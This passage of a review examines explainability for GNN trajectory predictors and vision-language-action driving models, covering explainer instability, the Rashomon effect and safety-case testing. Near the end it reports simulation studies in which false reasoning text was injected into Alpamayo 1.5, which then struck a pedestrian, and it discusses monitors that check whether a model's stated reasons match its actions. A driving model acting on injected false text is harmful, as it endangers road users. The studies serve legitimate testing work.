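where X₁ is the information about the surrounding road users, X₂ the target's own movement, T the compressed version of X₁, and Y the true path. I(A; B | C) is the mutual information, or how much A and B reveal about each other when C is already known. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the path, and the second penalises keeping anything else. The number β sets the balance between them. GSAT limits information in a similar way, but does so by dropping edges. The bottleneck needs no labels of who is relevant.

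The last column shows how much the error changed when noise was added to the recorded movements (nuScenes models) or when non-causal road users were deleted (Waymo models).

| Model | minADE, without and with the bottleneck | Change in error, without and with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.203 → 1.191 | 1.48% → 1.33% |
| LAformer | 1.604 → 1.627 | 2.06% → 0.71% |
| MTR | 0.673 → 0.664 | 12.7% → 11.6% |
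| EDA | 0.654 → 0.640 | 17.0% → 14.8% |
| BeTop | 0.988 → 1.018 | Not tested |

Accuracy improved slightly for three models and fell for two. QEANet's gain of 0.012 m is no larger than the usual variation between its training runs. All four models tested for robustness became less sensitive, and LAformer's sensitivity fell by far the most.

The bottleneck also reduced the models' sensitivity to the deletion of causal road users, from 62% to 58% for MTR and from 73% to 66% for EDA. Jost and colleagues count this as a gain in robustness, which is questionable because the forecast ought to change if the car ahead is braking and someone deletes it from the scene. A model that reacts less may be giving that car too little weight.

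With the bottleneck, separately trained models still differed in which road users were helpful, and no more of the causal road users were helpful than before. However, those that were helpful to all five models improved the forecast more strongly.

### A faithful explanation of a faulty model

When an explanation highlights a person standing on the pavement well away from the car's path, either the explanation is wrong or the model relies on that person to make its prediction. If the model does, the explanation is faithful and the model is flawed. An engineer who rejects the explanation because it looks absurd will miss that flaw.

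She can find out which it is by deleting the person, rebuilding the graph and running the model again. If the forecast drifts towards the pavement, the model was using the person to locate the edge of the road. For XHGP, an obvious fix would be to add road boundaries to the map and retrain the model. If the forecast stays the same, she should check whether other people along the same pavement provide the same information. If they don't, she should suspect the explanation method.

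The opposite mistake is to trust a model because its explanation looks sensible. In *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated Shapley values for a predictor that combines attention with a diffusion model, which generates paths from random noise. On Waymo data, the map contributed most to accuracy, followed by traffic signals, neighbouring road users and then the target's own past motion. They argue that this ranking matches human driving and so shows that the model has learned correctly.

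That argument is flawed because plausibility is not the same as correctness. A model could rely mainly on the map and still use it badly, for instance by assuming that everyone stays in their lane, which would have been wrong for the woman in Tempe. It also isn't obvious that past movement should matter least, since a map doesn't show how fast a car is moving, although Liu and colleagues consider the past redundant once the model has the map.

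The ranking differs from that of Makansi and colleagues, who found that the past dominated, but the two are not directly comparable because Makansi and colleagues compared the past only with neighbours and gave the map no score. Liu and colleagues' way of combining values also favours neighbours and traffic signals, because they took the highest value for each of these in a scene but averaged the values for the map and the past.

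### Graphs of what people consider relevant

Some researchers try to make the scene itself easier to explain. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) replaces coordinates with relations that can be put into words. Each object in a recording is a node, and the edge between two objects lists how they were positioned relative to each other in every frame where both appeared.

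The relations come from rectangle algebra, in which each object is represented by a rectangle around it. Two rectangles are compared along each axis, where one can, for instance, come before the other, overlap it or lie inside it. There are 13 possibilities per axis, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 relations. For example, "overlaps, precedes" means the first object partly overlaps the second along one axis and lies entirely before it along the other. On nuScenes, the program took less than half a second per frame to build or update these graphs. The original version contains no distances or speeds, so it cannot distinguish a pedestrian 3 m ahead from one 30 m ahead if their rectangles are in the same order.

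In *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) added rough distance categories, from "very close" to "very far", and relations that describe movement. They then trained a GNN to pick out the objects relevant to the automated car. The GNN has two graph attention layers, followed by a small network that takes the car, one other object and the edge between them as input and predicts whether that object is relevant.

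The right answers came from DriveLM, a set of human annotations for nuScenes. Annotators chose key frames from the recordings and key objects within those frames, then answered questions about what each object was doing and how the car should respond (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023). Five experts based the questions on how people make driving decisions. Checkers inspected a tenth of each batch and sent the whole batch back if too many answers were wrong. DriveLM covers 4,871 frames, and the GNN study used 2,465 graphs with at least one relevant object.

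| Method | Flagged objects that were relevant (precision) | Relevant objects found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| AdaBoost | 9.4% | 74.7% |
| Random forest | 8.8% | 71.9% |

AdaBoost and the random forest are older methods that combine many simple rules and consider each pair of objects separately. The GNN processes the whole scene and raised far fewer false alarms, but it also missed more of the relevant objects. Its recall was therefore lower, although Belmecheri and colleagues describe it as better on all measures. More than four in five of the objects that even the GNN flagged were irrelevant according to the labels. Some of these may be reasonable choices, because the training data label only one object per frame as relevant. If a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle both give the car a reason to brake, a model that flags both is marked wrong on one of them.

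Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here because nearly all objects are irrelevant. A version of the GNN trained with a standard loss was 96% accurate but identified only 7% of the relevant objects.

The relations in these graphs are easy to read, but Belmecheri and colleagues acknowledge that the inner workings of the GNN that uses them remain somewhat opaque. The GNN also learns to imitate annotators, so if it flags a pedestrian, this suggests that a person would consider her relevant but doesn't show whether the car's trajectory predictor used information about her. An engineer can use such a flag to choose which road user to delete from the predictor's input. If deleting her leaves the forecast unchanged and no one else in the scene gives the car a reason to brake, the predictor has probably overlooked her.

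## Do equally accurate models, or repeated runs, give the same reasons?

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because they come from separately trained models, from separate runs of an explainer on one model, or from slightly different versions of the scene.

When equally accurate models give different reasons, researchers call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set is a set of different models that perform almost equally well on the same task. For example, if a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle appear together in every recorded braking scene, one training run could produce a model that brakes only for pedestrians, while another could produce one that brakes only for stopped vehicles. Both models would make the right decision in every recording, but faithful explanations of their decisions would have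 nothing in common.

### Thirty-two GNNs and a hundred tree models

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 2,131 scenes from nuScenes, using the qualitative scene graphs described earlier. The models predict the automated car's action as one of 12 combinations of direction and speed. The method then identifies the object that contributed most to the car's actual action, and SHAP, a technique based on Shapley values, ranks that object's features, such as its distance and relative movement.

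They trained 116 GNNs from different random seeds and kept the 32 that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance. They also trained 100 gradient-boosted tree models, which all performed within 2% of each other. Each of these models combines many small decision trees and considers the car and one other object at a time.

To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12·S / (m²·(n³ − n))

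Here m is the number of models and n is the number of features. Each feature's total is the sum of the ranks the models gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two models both rank three features 1, 2, 3, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second model reverses the order, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

| Models | W, all predictions | W, correct predictions |
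|---|---|---|
| GNNs | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |

A prediction counts as correct here if the model picked the object that human annotators had labelled as relevant.

Even a W of 0.07 overstates the agreement between the GNNs, because random rankings from m models have an average W of 1/m, or 0.03 for 32 models. After correcting for this, the average correlation between two GNNs' rankings is 0.04, compared with 0.31 for two tree models. Some of the disagreement may arise because two models picked different objects, so SHAP ranked the features of different objects.

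The doubling of W to 0.14 on correct predictions is weak evidence that the GNNs agree more when they are right. If only seven of the 32 models picked the right object in a scene, random rankings would average 0.14, and with a single correct model W is always 1. Spieker and colleagues read the highest value reported for correct GNN predictions, 1.00, as perfect agreement, but it could come from a scene in which only one model was right. The rise for the trees is harder to explain this way, because only about eight of the 100 models would have to be right in a scene.

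### Did the models agree on the top features?

Agreement looked much better when Spieker and colleagues compared only which features were in each model's top few. They measured this with a version of Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and is meant to be 0 for agreement by chance. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features, which they call reassuring.

Part of the improvement is real in principle, because looking only at the top features removes noise. Most of the 45 features probably contribute almost nothing to a given prediction, so their order is close to arbitrary, yet a swap between ranks 40 and 41 affects W as much as one between ranks 1 and 2.

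But this version of kappa also counts agreement about which features are *not* at the top, and it assumes that two models would agree on each feature half the time by chance. Suppose two GNNs name different features as the most important. They still agree that the other 43 are not the most important, which is 96% agreement and gives a kappa of 0.91. If the models picked their top features at random, the expected value would be

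(1 − 2k/45)²

for the top k features, or 0.91 for one feature, 0.60 for five and 0.31 for ten. The published range of 0.6 to 0.9 is therefore roughly what random choices would produce, and so is the decline that Spieker and colleagues found in the GNNs' agreement as k grew. The trees' agreement held up better as k grew, which fits their higher W. On this measure, correct GNN predictions agreed less than all predictions did, the opposite of the result for W.

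Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes of the disagreement. The data may contain several equally good reasons for an action, such as a person on the crosswalk and a ball rolling into the street. Or the GNNs may be larger than the task requires, so they can compute the same output in many ways. They conclude that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem and not just a result of how the models are built. But the gap between the GNNs and the trees suggests that the choice of model also matters a good deal. Spieker and colleagues don't report how much SHAP's estimates vary when it is run repeatedly on the same trained GNN.

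### Explaining one model several times

That variation is large for GNNExplainer. Its random starting mask can determine which of several sufficient reasons it keeps. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that had classified a film review as positive. The review says that the film won't win any Academy Awards but will "definitely win some hearts". One run of GNNExplainer selected those last words, while another selected "win academy awards", which the review says the film won't do.

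In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph. On average, 37% to 77% of the selected edges differed between runs, depending on the dataset. More computation may not help. Di Mauro and colleagues tried up to 1,600 rounds of optimisation instead of their usual 100 and still could not show that the rankings had stabilised.

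*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared this variation with the effect of changing the model, using the Jaccard index described earlier to measure the overlap between ten-edge explanations. RCExplainer, the other method in the table, trains on a whole dataset and looks for edges that stay important under small changes. The figures are averages of the published results.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, same GNN | GNNExplainer, different GNN | RCExplainer, same GNN | RCExplainer, different GNN |
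|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.18 means two explanations share about three of their ten edges. The 0.80 for AIDS is partly due to the small size of its molecules, which have only 16 bonds on average, so two random selections of ten would share about six. Traffic graphs have hundreds of edges, so IMDB-B, with almost 100 per graph, is the closer comparison.

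GNNExplainer's explanations differed almost as much between two runs on one GNN as between a GCN and another type of GNN. If an engineer used it to compare two models, the differences would mostly come from its random starts. RCExplainer was much more consistent on a single GNN, and its explanations changed markedly between GNNs. This is some evidence that the models relied on different edges, although GNNs of different types may also differ in accuracy.

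Different runs gave explanations of similar quality, which *GNNX-BENCH* takes as a sign that several good explanations exist. Zhao and colleagues see the cause in the objective, which asks only that the explanation preserve the output. They add a term that also compares the model's internal numbers:

λ · Σ ‖h_v(full graph) − h_v(explanation)‖²

where h_v is what node v holds after each layer and the sum runs over all nodes and layers. In the braking example, the full scene and the pedestrian alone both give a score of 1, but the messages add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If that sum counts as an internal number and λ is large enough, the best mask keeps both the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle, whatever the starting point.

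On graphs with planted grids, the extra term reduced the average distance between two runs' top six edges from 4.39 to 2.72 for GNNExplainer and from 1.38 to 0.19 for PGExplainer. This distance is the number of edges to add or delete to turn one explanation into the other. GNNExplainer remained quite inconsistent between runs.

According to Tai and colleagues, most self-explaining models sample edges at random during training but use fixed edge weights afterwards, so a trained model gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same scene. The drawback is that the predictor then receives a kind of input it was not trained on.

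### Small changes to the scene

An explanation can also change when the graph changes slightly, even if the prediction stays the same. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which changing a few edges greatly altered the output of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer while the GNN still classified the graph correctly. On the road, sensor noise could have a similar effect without an attacker, for example by shifting a pedestrian's measured position across the distance limit for an edge.

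Some of these changes are correct. If the stopped vehicle in the braking example drives off, the car still brakes, but the complete explanation shrinks from two road users to one. Engineers should also compare any change with the variation between runs on the original scene. *GNNX-BENCH* found that when random edges were added to the graph, GNNExplainer's new explanations overlapped less with the originals than PGExplainer's and RCExplainer's did, but GNNExplainer's random starts alone could account for much of this difference. Plain gradients have no random start, and *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) found them at least as stable as the other methods it tested.

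Li and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test. Their method, XGNNCert, divides all possible pairs of nodes into groups, for example 70. It then builds one graph per group, containing the real edges from that group and all possible edges, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups. The GNN classifies each graph, and the majority class becomes the prediction. An ordinary explainer then scores the edges in each graph that received that class, and the edges that most often score highly become the explanation.

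Adding or deleting one edge of the original graph changes only one of the 70 graphs, because the set of possible edges is the same whatever the original contains. Each change can therefore move at most one vote from the leader to a rival, so M changes cannot overturn a lead of more than 2M votes. If "brake" wins by 45 votes to 25, for example, it still wins after any nine changes. The same reasoning, applied to the votes for edges, guarantees that a certain number of edges stay in the explanation.

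On small artificial graphs with about 16 edges each, an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes would leave at least two edges of the correct explanation in place. When an attacker changed two edges outside the explanation, at most 7.4% of XGNNCert's selected edges changed, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence.

The guarantee applies to the voting model, not to the engineer's original GNN. A manufacturer would have to put the voting model in the car, where 70 runs of 10 milliseconds each take 0.7 seconds unless they run in parallel. With 70 groups, a GIN's accuracy on one set of molecules fell from 80% to 71%, although Li and colleagues say that prediction does not suffer. The share of correct edges in PGExplainer's explanations fell from 53% to 37% on the same molecules but hardly changed on the artificial graphs.

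XGNNCert is also a poor fit for trajectory prediction. It covers added and deleted edges but not changes to a road user's position or speed, which are the usual sensor errors. It classifies whole graphs, and Li and colleagues explain that a prediction about one node, such as the focal agent, would require dividing the graph differently.

Funke and colleagues call an explanation "stable" if it passes the random-value test described earlier. Two explanations with no elements in common can both pass, so a stable explanation may still differ from one run to the next.

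Confidence estimates are a more modest aim. *NICE* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on "confidence-aware" explanations of GNNs, and Spieker and colleagues propose using the variation between explanations as a measure of uncertainty. One could simply run the explainer 20 times and report how often each road user appears in the explanation. If the pedestrian appears in 11 runs and the stopped vehicle in nine, the engineer at least learns there are two candidates. A pedestrian who appears in all 20 could still be the wrong answer, because the explainer can make the same mistake every time.

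### Retraining before every release

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its predictor each month, and the explanation of one test scene changes from the pedestrian to the stopped vehicle. The explainer may be unreliable, in which case the change isn't evidence about the new model. The engineer should then not delay the release or look for a fault because of the change, but she also can't cite last month's reassuring explanation as evidence. With GNNExplainer, an unreliable explanation is the more likely cause unless repeated runs on each version of the predictor give consistent explanations.

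The other reading is that both explanations are faithful and the two versions brake for different reasons. Jost and colleagues' results described earlier support this, because separately trained copies of QEANet disagreed far more than repeated runs of one copy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that such models "are not interchangeable", even when their test performance is indistinguishable. In *GNNX-BENCH*, GNNs retrained without the edges in the explanations often recovered the correct predictions, so the remaining data was evidently enough to reach the same answer another way.

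If the versions do differ, evidence about what the old one relied on may not apply to the new one. For example, a dependence on parked vans that engineers removed in March could return in April with no change in test error. The manufacturer would have to repeat its checks for every release, but it could also train several equally accurate candidates and choose the one whose reasons do best in those checks. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) tests on images whether a single model can be used to predict where others would disagree, which could reduce the number of candidates to train.

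Matching explanations don't prove that two models work alike. Zhao and colleagues trained one GNN on graphs in which only a planted motif indicated the class, and another on graphs in which the background usually indicated it too. The second was 99% accurate on graphs like those it was trained on but only 77% accurate when the background carried no information, so it clearly relied on the background. PGExplainer pointed to the motif about equally for both models, scoring 0.71 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. With the extra term for internal numbers, it scored 0.80 for the first model and 0.27 for the second, which revealed the difference.

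The engineer can often decide between the two readings without an explainer. She runs the old and new versions on the same scenes with only the pedestrian deleted, then only the stopped vehicle, then both. If deleting the pedestrian alone moves the old version's forecast by 3 m and the new one's by 0.2 m, the models differ. If both forecasts change only when both road users are gone, the versions respond to these deletions in the same way, and the explainer probably returned a different one of two sufficient reasons for each version.

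## What can engineers do with an explanation today?

An engineer who can delete road users from the input and rerun the model already has a strong way to find out which ones affect its decision. An explanation is worth having only if it adds to this, for example by identifying a possible cause she would not have thought to test or by giving an answer while the car is still moving.

### Finding faults before release

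In the clearest case of researchers finding and reducing a fault in a traffic model, they did not use an explainer. Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users whom people had labelled as irrelevant and saw the forecasts change. They then made one model less sensitive to such deletions by randomly dropping stationary road users in training. XHGP's explanations led only to a suspicion that the model uses people on the pavement to locate the edge of the road. Nobody has yet confirmed this by adding road boundaries to the map and retraining.

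Alpamayo 1.5, a different kind of driving model from NVIDIA, provides a better example. It writes a sentence of reasons before it plans a path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty suburban road, the car got stuck in all four trials, and its sentences mentioned nonexistent obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced those sentences with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. The sentences had pointed to the cause, and replacing them confirmed it. This diagnosed the fault but did not repair it, since a permanent instruction to accelerate would be unsafe. The fault may also be partly due to the simulator, whose images differ from the real recordings in the model's training data.

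None of these studies measured whether engineers find more faults with explanations than without them. To test this with known faults, researchers could train ten predictors, five of them on scenes where a parked van stands at nearly every crossing, and ask engineers to pick out the ones that rely on vans. One group would get only test errors and forecasts, a second would also get explanations, and a third would get a tool for deleting road users from scenes instead of explanations. The test needs the five sound models to reveal false alarms, because an explainer that highlights vans at random would make engineers suspicious of all ten.

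The third group might do well. Testing every road user and every pair in a scene with 20 road users takes about two seconds, so ten thousand scenes could be tested overnight, in less than six hours. Explainers are more useful where there are too many combinations to try, such as among hundreds of edges or the moments in each road user's history.

### Which methods fit into a planning cycle?

An automated car revises its plan several times a second. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, cars did so ten times a second, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests of an earlier model in the same family. A tenth of a second is therefore a reasonable limit for an explanation that has to be ready before the next plan.

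The table gives estimated running times for the main methods, assuming each step takes 10 milliseconds. A step is one run of the model, including a gradient calculation where needed.

| Method | Work per explanation | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | None beyond the prediction | No extra time |
| Plain gradient | 1 step | 0.01 s |
| PGExplainer, already trained | 1 step and a small network | Just over 0.01 s |
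| Deleting each of 20 road users | 20 steps | 0.2 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 steps | 0.5 s |
| GNNExplainer | 100 to 300 steps | 1 to 3 s |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Up to 500 steps | Up to 5 s |
| SubgraphX, first attempt with 30 nodes | Up to 90,000 steps | Up to 15 minutes |

Only the first three methods finish within a tenth of a second. A car with spare processors could also run the deletions and Integrated Gradients in that time, because their steps are independent and can run in parallel. GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer can't be sped up this way, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. These two methods and SubgraphX are suitable only for analysis after the event.

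Most published timings of explanation methods come from graphs that don't represent traffic. For example, Villia and colleagues found that specialised counterfactual methods took 0.1 to 11.4 seconds per molecule. There seem to be no comparable timings for a traffic predictor running on a car's own computer.

Engineers also need to check any claim that a method works "in real time" against the planning cycle. Belmecheri and colleagues use the phrase for their qualitative scene graphs, which an ordinary desktop processor built or updated in under half a second per frame. This was fast enough for their recordings, which contain about two frames per second. But a car that plans ten times a second would make up to five plans while the processor handled one frame. That time covers only building or updating the graph, not explaining a prediction made from it.

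Methods at the other extreme replay a whole drive or task. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, did this for a robot arm. They divided each task into phases, replaced one type of input (a camera view, the arm's own position or the written instruction) in one or more phases, and let the robot continue from wherever the change had led it. They estimated Shapley values from 128 random orders. With three phases and four types of input, that takes 128 × 13 = 1,664 replays, or more than four and a half hours at ten seconds each. But the result includes the later consequences of an early change. The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks, which an explanation of a single moment would miss. A crash investigator with a good simulator could use the same approach to find out, for example, whether a missed detection four seconds before impact still mattered at the end.

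A car can save a fast explanation to its recorder or show it on a passenger's screen. It can also make a rough check of the explanation by deleting the highest-ranked road user, then keeping only that road user. These tests add two steps, so a gradient explanation with both would take 30 milliseconds. It is harder to decide what the planner should do if the explanation fails, because braking hard whenever an explanation looks doubtful would create a new danger for the cars behind.

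### What could an explanation prove in a safety case?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim in its safety case that its model "does not rely on parked cars when it yields". The claim needs a definition that someone can test. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, sort the objects in recorded scenes into three groups:

- An object is active if the automated car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different had the object been absent for the previous two seconds.
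- It is dormant if it has no such effect now but could gain one within half a second through a single realistic change, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
- Otherwise it is a distractor. Their example is a parked car on the shoulder.

These labels describe what should matter in the scene, but a model may depend on something else. To check, the manufacturer would have to remove the same objects from the model's input and compare the results with the labels. The labels also need checking, because a language model drafted them and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 scene graphs.

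The definition also shows that the claim is too broad. A parked car can pull out or its door can open, and a careful driver slows down beside a row of parked cars. A model that ignored them would be worse. A better claim might be: "On urban roads in daylight, this version yields to a visible pedestrian on a crossing whether or not a parked car is nearby, and a parked car beside an empty crossing does not make it stop."

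An explanation that gives parked cars a low score suggests that this claim is true. At least three sets of tests would have to support it:

1. Remove the parked cars from scenes in which the model yields to a pedestrian. It should still yield.
2. Remove the pedestrian and leave the parked cars. The model should now drive on, unless something else in the scene is a reason to stop.
3. Add parked cars to scenes with an empty crossing. The model should not start to yield.

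The first test is not enough on its own. A model that stops for either a pedestrian or a parked car passes it, because the pedestrian alone is enough to make the model stop. The second test detects this flaw. In all three tests, the engineer should rebuild the graph after each change and include control scenes in which she adds or removes something irrelevant, such as a litter bin.

The strength of the claim depends on the number of scenes. By the same reasoning as for crash rates, 3,000 randomly chosen scenes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than 0.1% of such scenes, while 100 scenes show only that it fails in no more than 3%. A single scene rules out only failure rates above 95%, so one explained scene is compatible with a model that relies on parked cars in nearly all other scenes. Three thousand frames from the same afternoon would also be much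 weaker evidence than 3,000 randomly chosen scenes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and together count as little more than one scene.

A network can also use different inputs in different circumstances. For example, a model might brake for pedestrians when the camera image is clear, but rely on parked cars as a sign of a crossing when the image is dark. A perfectly faithful explanation of a scene at noon would give parked cars a score of zero because they have no influence then, even though they decide whether the car stops at dusk. Even a guaranteed explanation, which holds for every combination of elements in one scene, does not cover a scene with different elements.

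*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists four safety problems of machine learning in cars, taken from earlier work by Salay and colleagues. Training is unstable, training data are incomplete, the measured error rate may be unreliable, and people cannot interpret the models. Explanations directly address the lack of interpretability. They can also help with incomplete data when they reveal a dependence that calls for new recordings. They do little about unreliable error rates or unstable training. Because training is unstable, equally accurate versions of a model can have different reasons for their decisions, so the manufacturer has to repeat its tests for each release. Atakishiyev and colleagues see "immense potential" for safety in interpretable methods. In this safety case, though, the explanation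 serves only as the manufacturer's reason for choosing the three sets of tests, and an assessor can question that reason. The UN rules do not appear to require an explanation even for this purpose.

### How explanations affect passengers

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a laboratory study at the University of Oxford with 39 participants. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) presents the same results. Each participant sat in a stationary driving simulator, wore a virtual-reality headset and took three automated rides of about four minutes each. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

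On one ride the explanations used vague terms, with "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two they used specific terms, which exposed mistakes such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of 22 explanations was wrong on the second ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the third. The car drove correctly on all three rides. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

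| Average result | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Participants were reliably more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the other two. Their wish to take over was also reliably stronger than on the ride with vague explanations, but not reliably stronger than on the ride with few errors. Perceived safety differed by only 0.04 points between specific, mostly correct explanations and vague ones. This difference is not statistically significant, so the data don't support Omeiza's conclusion that passengers felt safer with the specific explanations. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a related Oxford paper, concludes more cautiously that the level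 of detail may have no significant effect on perceived safety or anxiety but may influence the wish to take over.

All three rides included explanations, so the study cannot show whether passengers feel safer with explanations than without them. It does show that wrong explanations can unsettle people even when the driving is faultless. That reaction may be reasonable, since a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may well misjudge how fast they will move.

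The results for the ride with vague explanations are more worrying. Participants felt about as safe as on the ride with few errors, even though the vague wording could hide any recognition mistake. One participant wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanation was always correct. Omeiza cites earlier research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

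An unfaithful explanation would be harder for a passenger to detect than the mistakes in the Oxford study, which were visible through the windscreen. Suppose a car stops because of a parked van but announces "Stopping for a pedestrian" while a pedestrian is in view. Everything the passenger can see confirms the message, so she will probably trust the car more, and may stop watching the road before it reaches a pedestrian with no van nearby. The Oxford study did not test this. Its announcements came from a separate program with access to the simulator's own data, and the car followed a fixed route, so they did not explain a driving model's decisions. Testing it would require two rides with equally believable messages, one ride with faithful messages and one with unfaithful ones, followed by a situation in which the difference matters.

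### Driving models that give reasons in words

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes camera images and outputs both text and a path. A typical output is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", followed by the path. These models use transformers on images instead of a traffic graph, so there are no edges between road users to score, but researchers can still remove objects or change the text.

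The reasons in the training data are often reconstructions. In one procedure, described in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a program first works out what the car did from a recording of the three seconds before and six seconds after the moment in question. Vision-language models then propose reasons that fit the scene and this behaviour, and the most consistent one becomes the label. Nobody asks the driver, so if a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle were both in the road, the label may name either one. A model trained on such labels learns to produce plausible reasons, but whether they are faithful depends on how the model uses them.

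*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some designs compute the text and the path separately from the same image features, so the text may be a justification after the fact. It also notes that generating long passages of text is too slow for real-time driving. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that generating the reasons was the main bottleneck in Alpamayo 1.

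In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text produced by four models affects their driving path. They left the images unchanged and either deleted the text or changed the decision in it, for instance from left to right. They then measured how far the path moved on average, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side stated in the text.

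| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 46% |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5, but only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. The direction Alpamayo 1.5 stated matched its path no more often than chance. This result may understate the match, because the test is based only on which side the path ends on. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right around a truck can still end up to the left of where it started.

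Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images objects that the models had named in their reasons. The new text never treated an erased object as still present, which suggests that the reasons depend on the images. But the path did not always change when the text did. In one case the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same.

Nguyen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator. When they gave ORION text from a moment when it had braked, its planned distance over the next three seconds shrank by an average of 0.44 m. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. The text therefore influences ORION's path, but not through its meaning. With Alpamayo 1.5, a false report of a car ahead left the vehicle 20 m behind its normal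 position after six seconds.

A model whose path depends on the text it writes can also act on false text. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false statement that the road was clear. It hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it wrote its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because the simulated images were unfamiliar to the model and may have led it to rely more on the text.

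A model that answers questions about a scene well may still drive badly. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, questions about causes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. A model's score had no statistical relation to the accuracy of its paths.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies checking during the drive whether the model's text agrees with its planned path. Disagreement is a useful warning that one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. By Nguyen and colleagues' measure, ORION's text and actions agreed at least 74% of the time in every type of scene, although its path did not depend on the meaning of the text. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% as the car approached a stopped vehicle, partly because the model kept outputting instructions to slow down when the car was already crawling.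 A monitor based on this measure would have raised more alarms about Alpamayo 1.5, even though its text was more closely connected to its driving than ORION's was.
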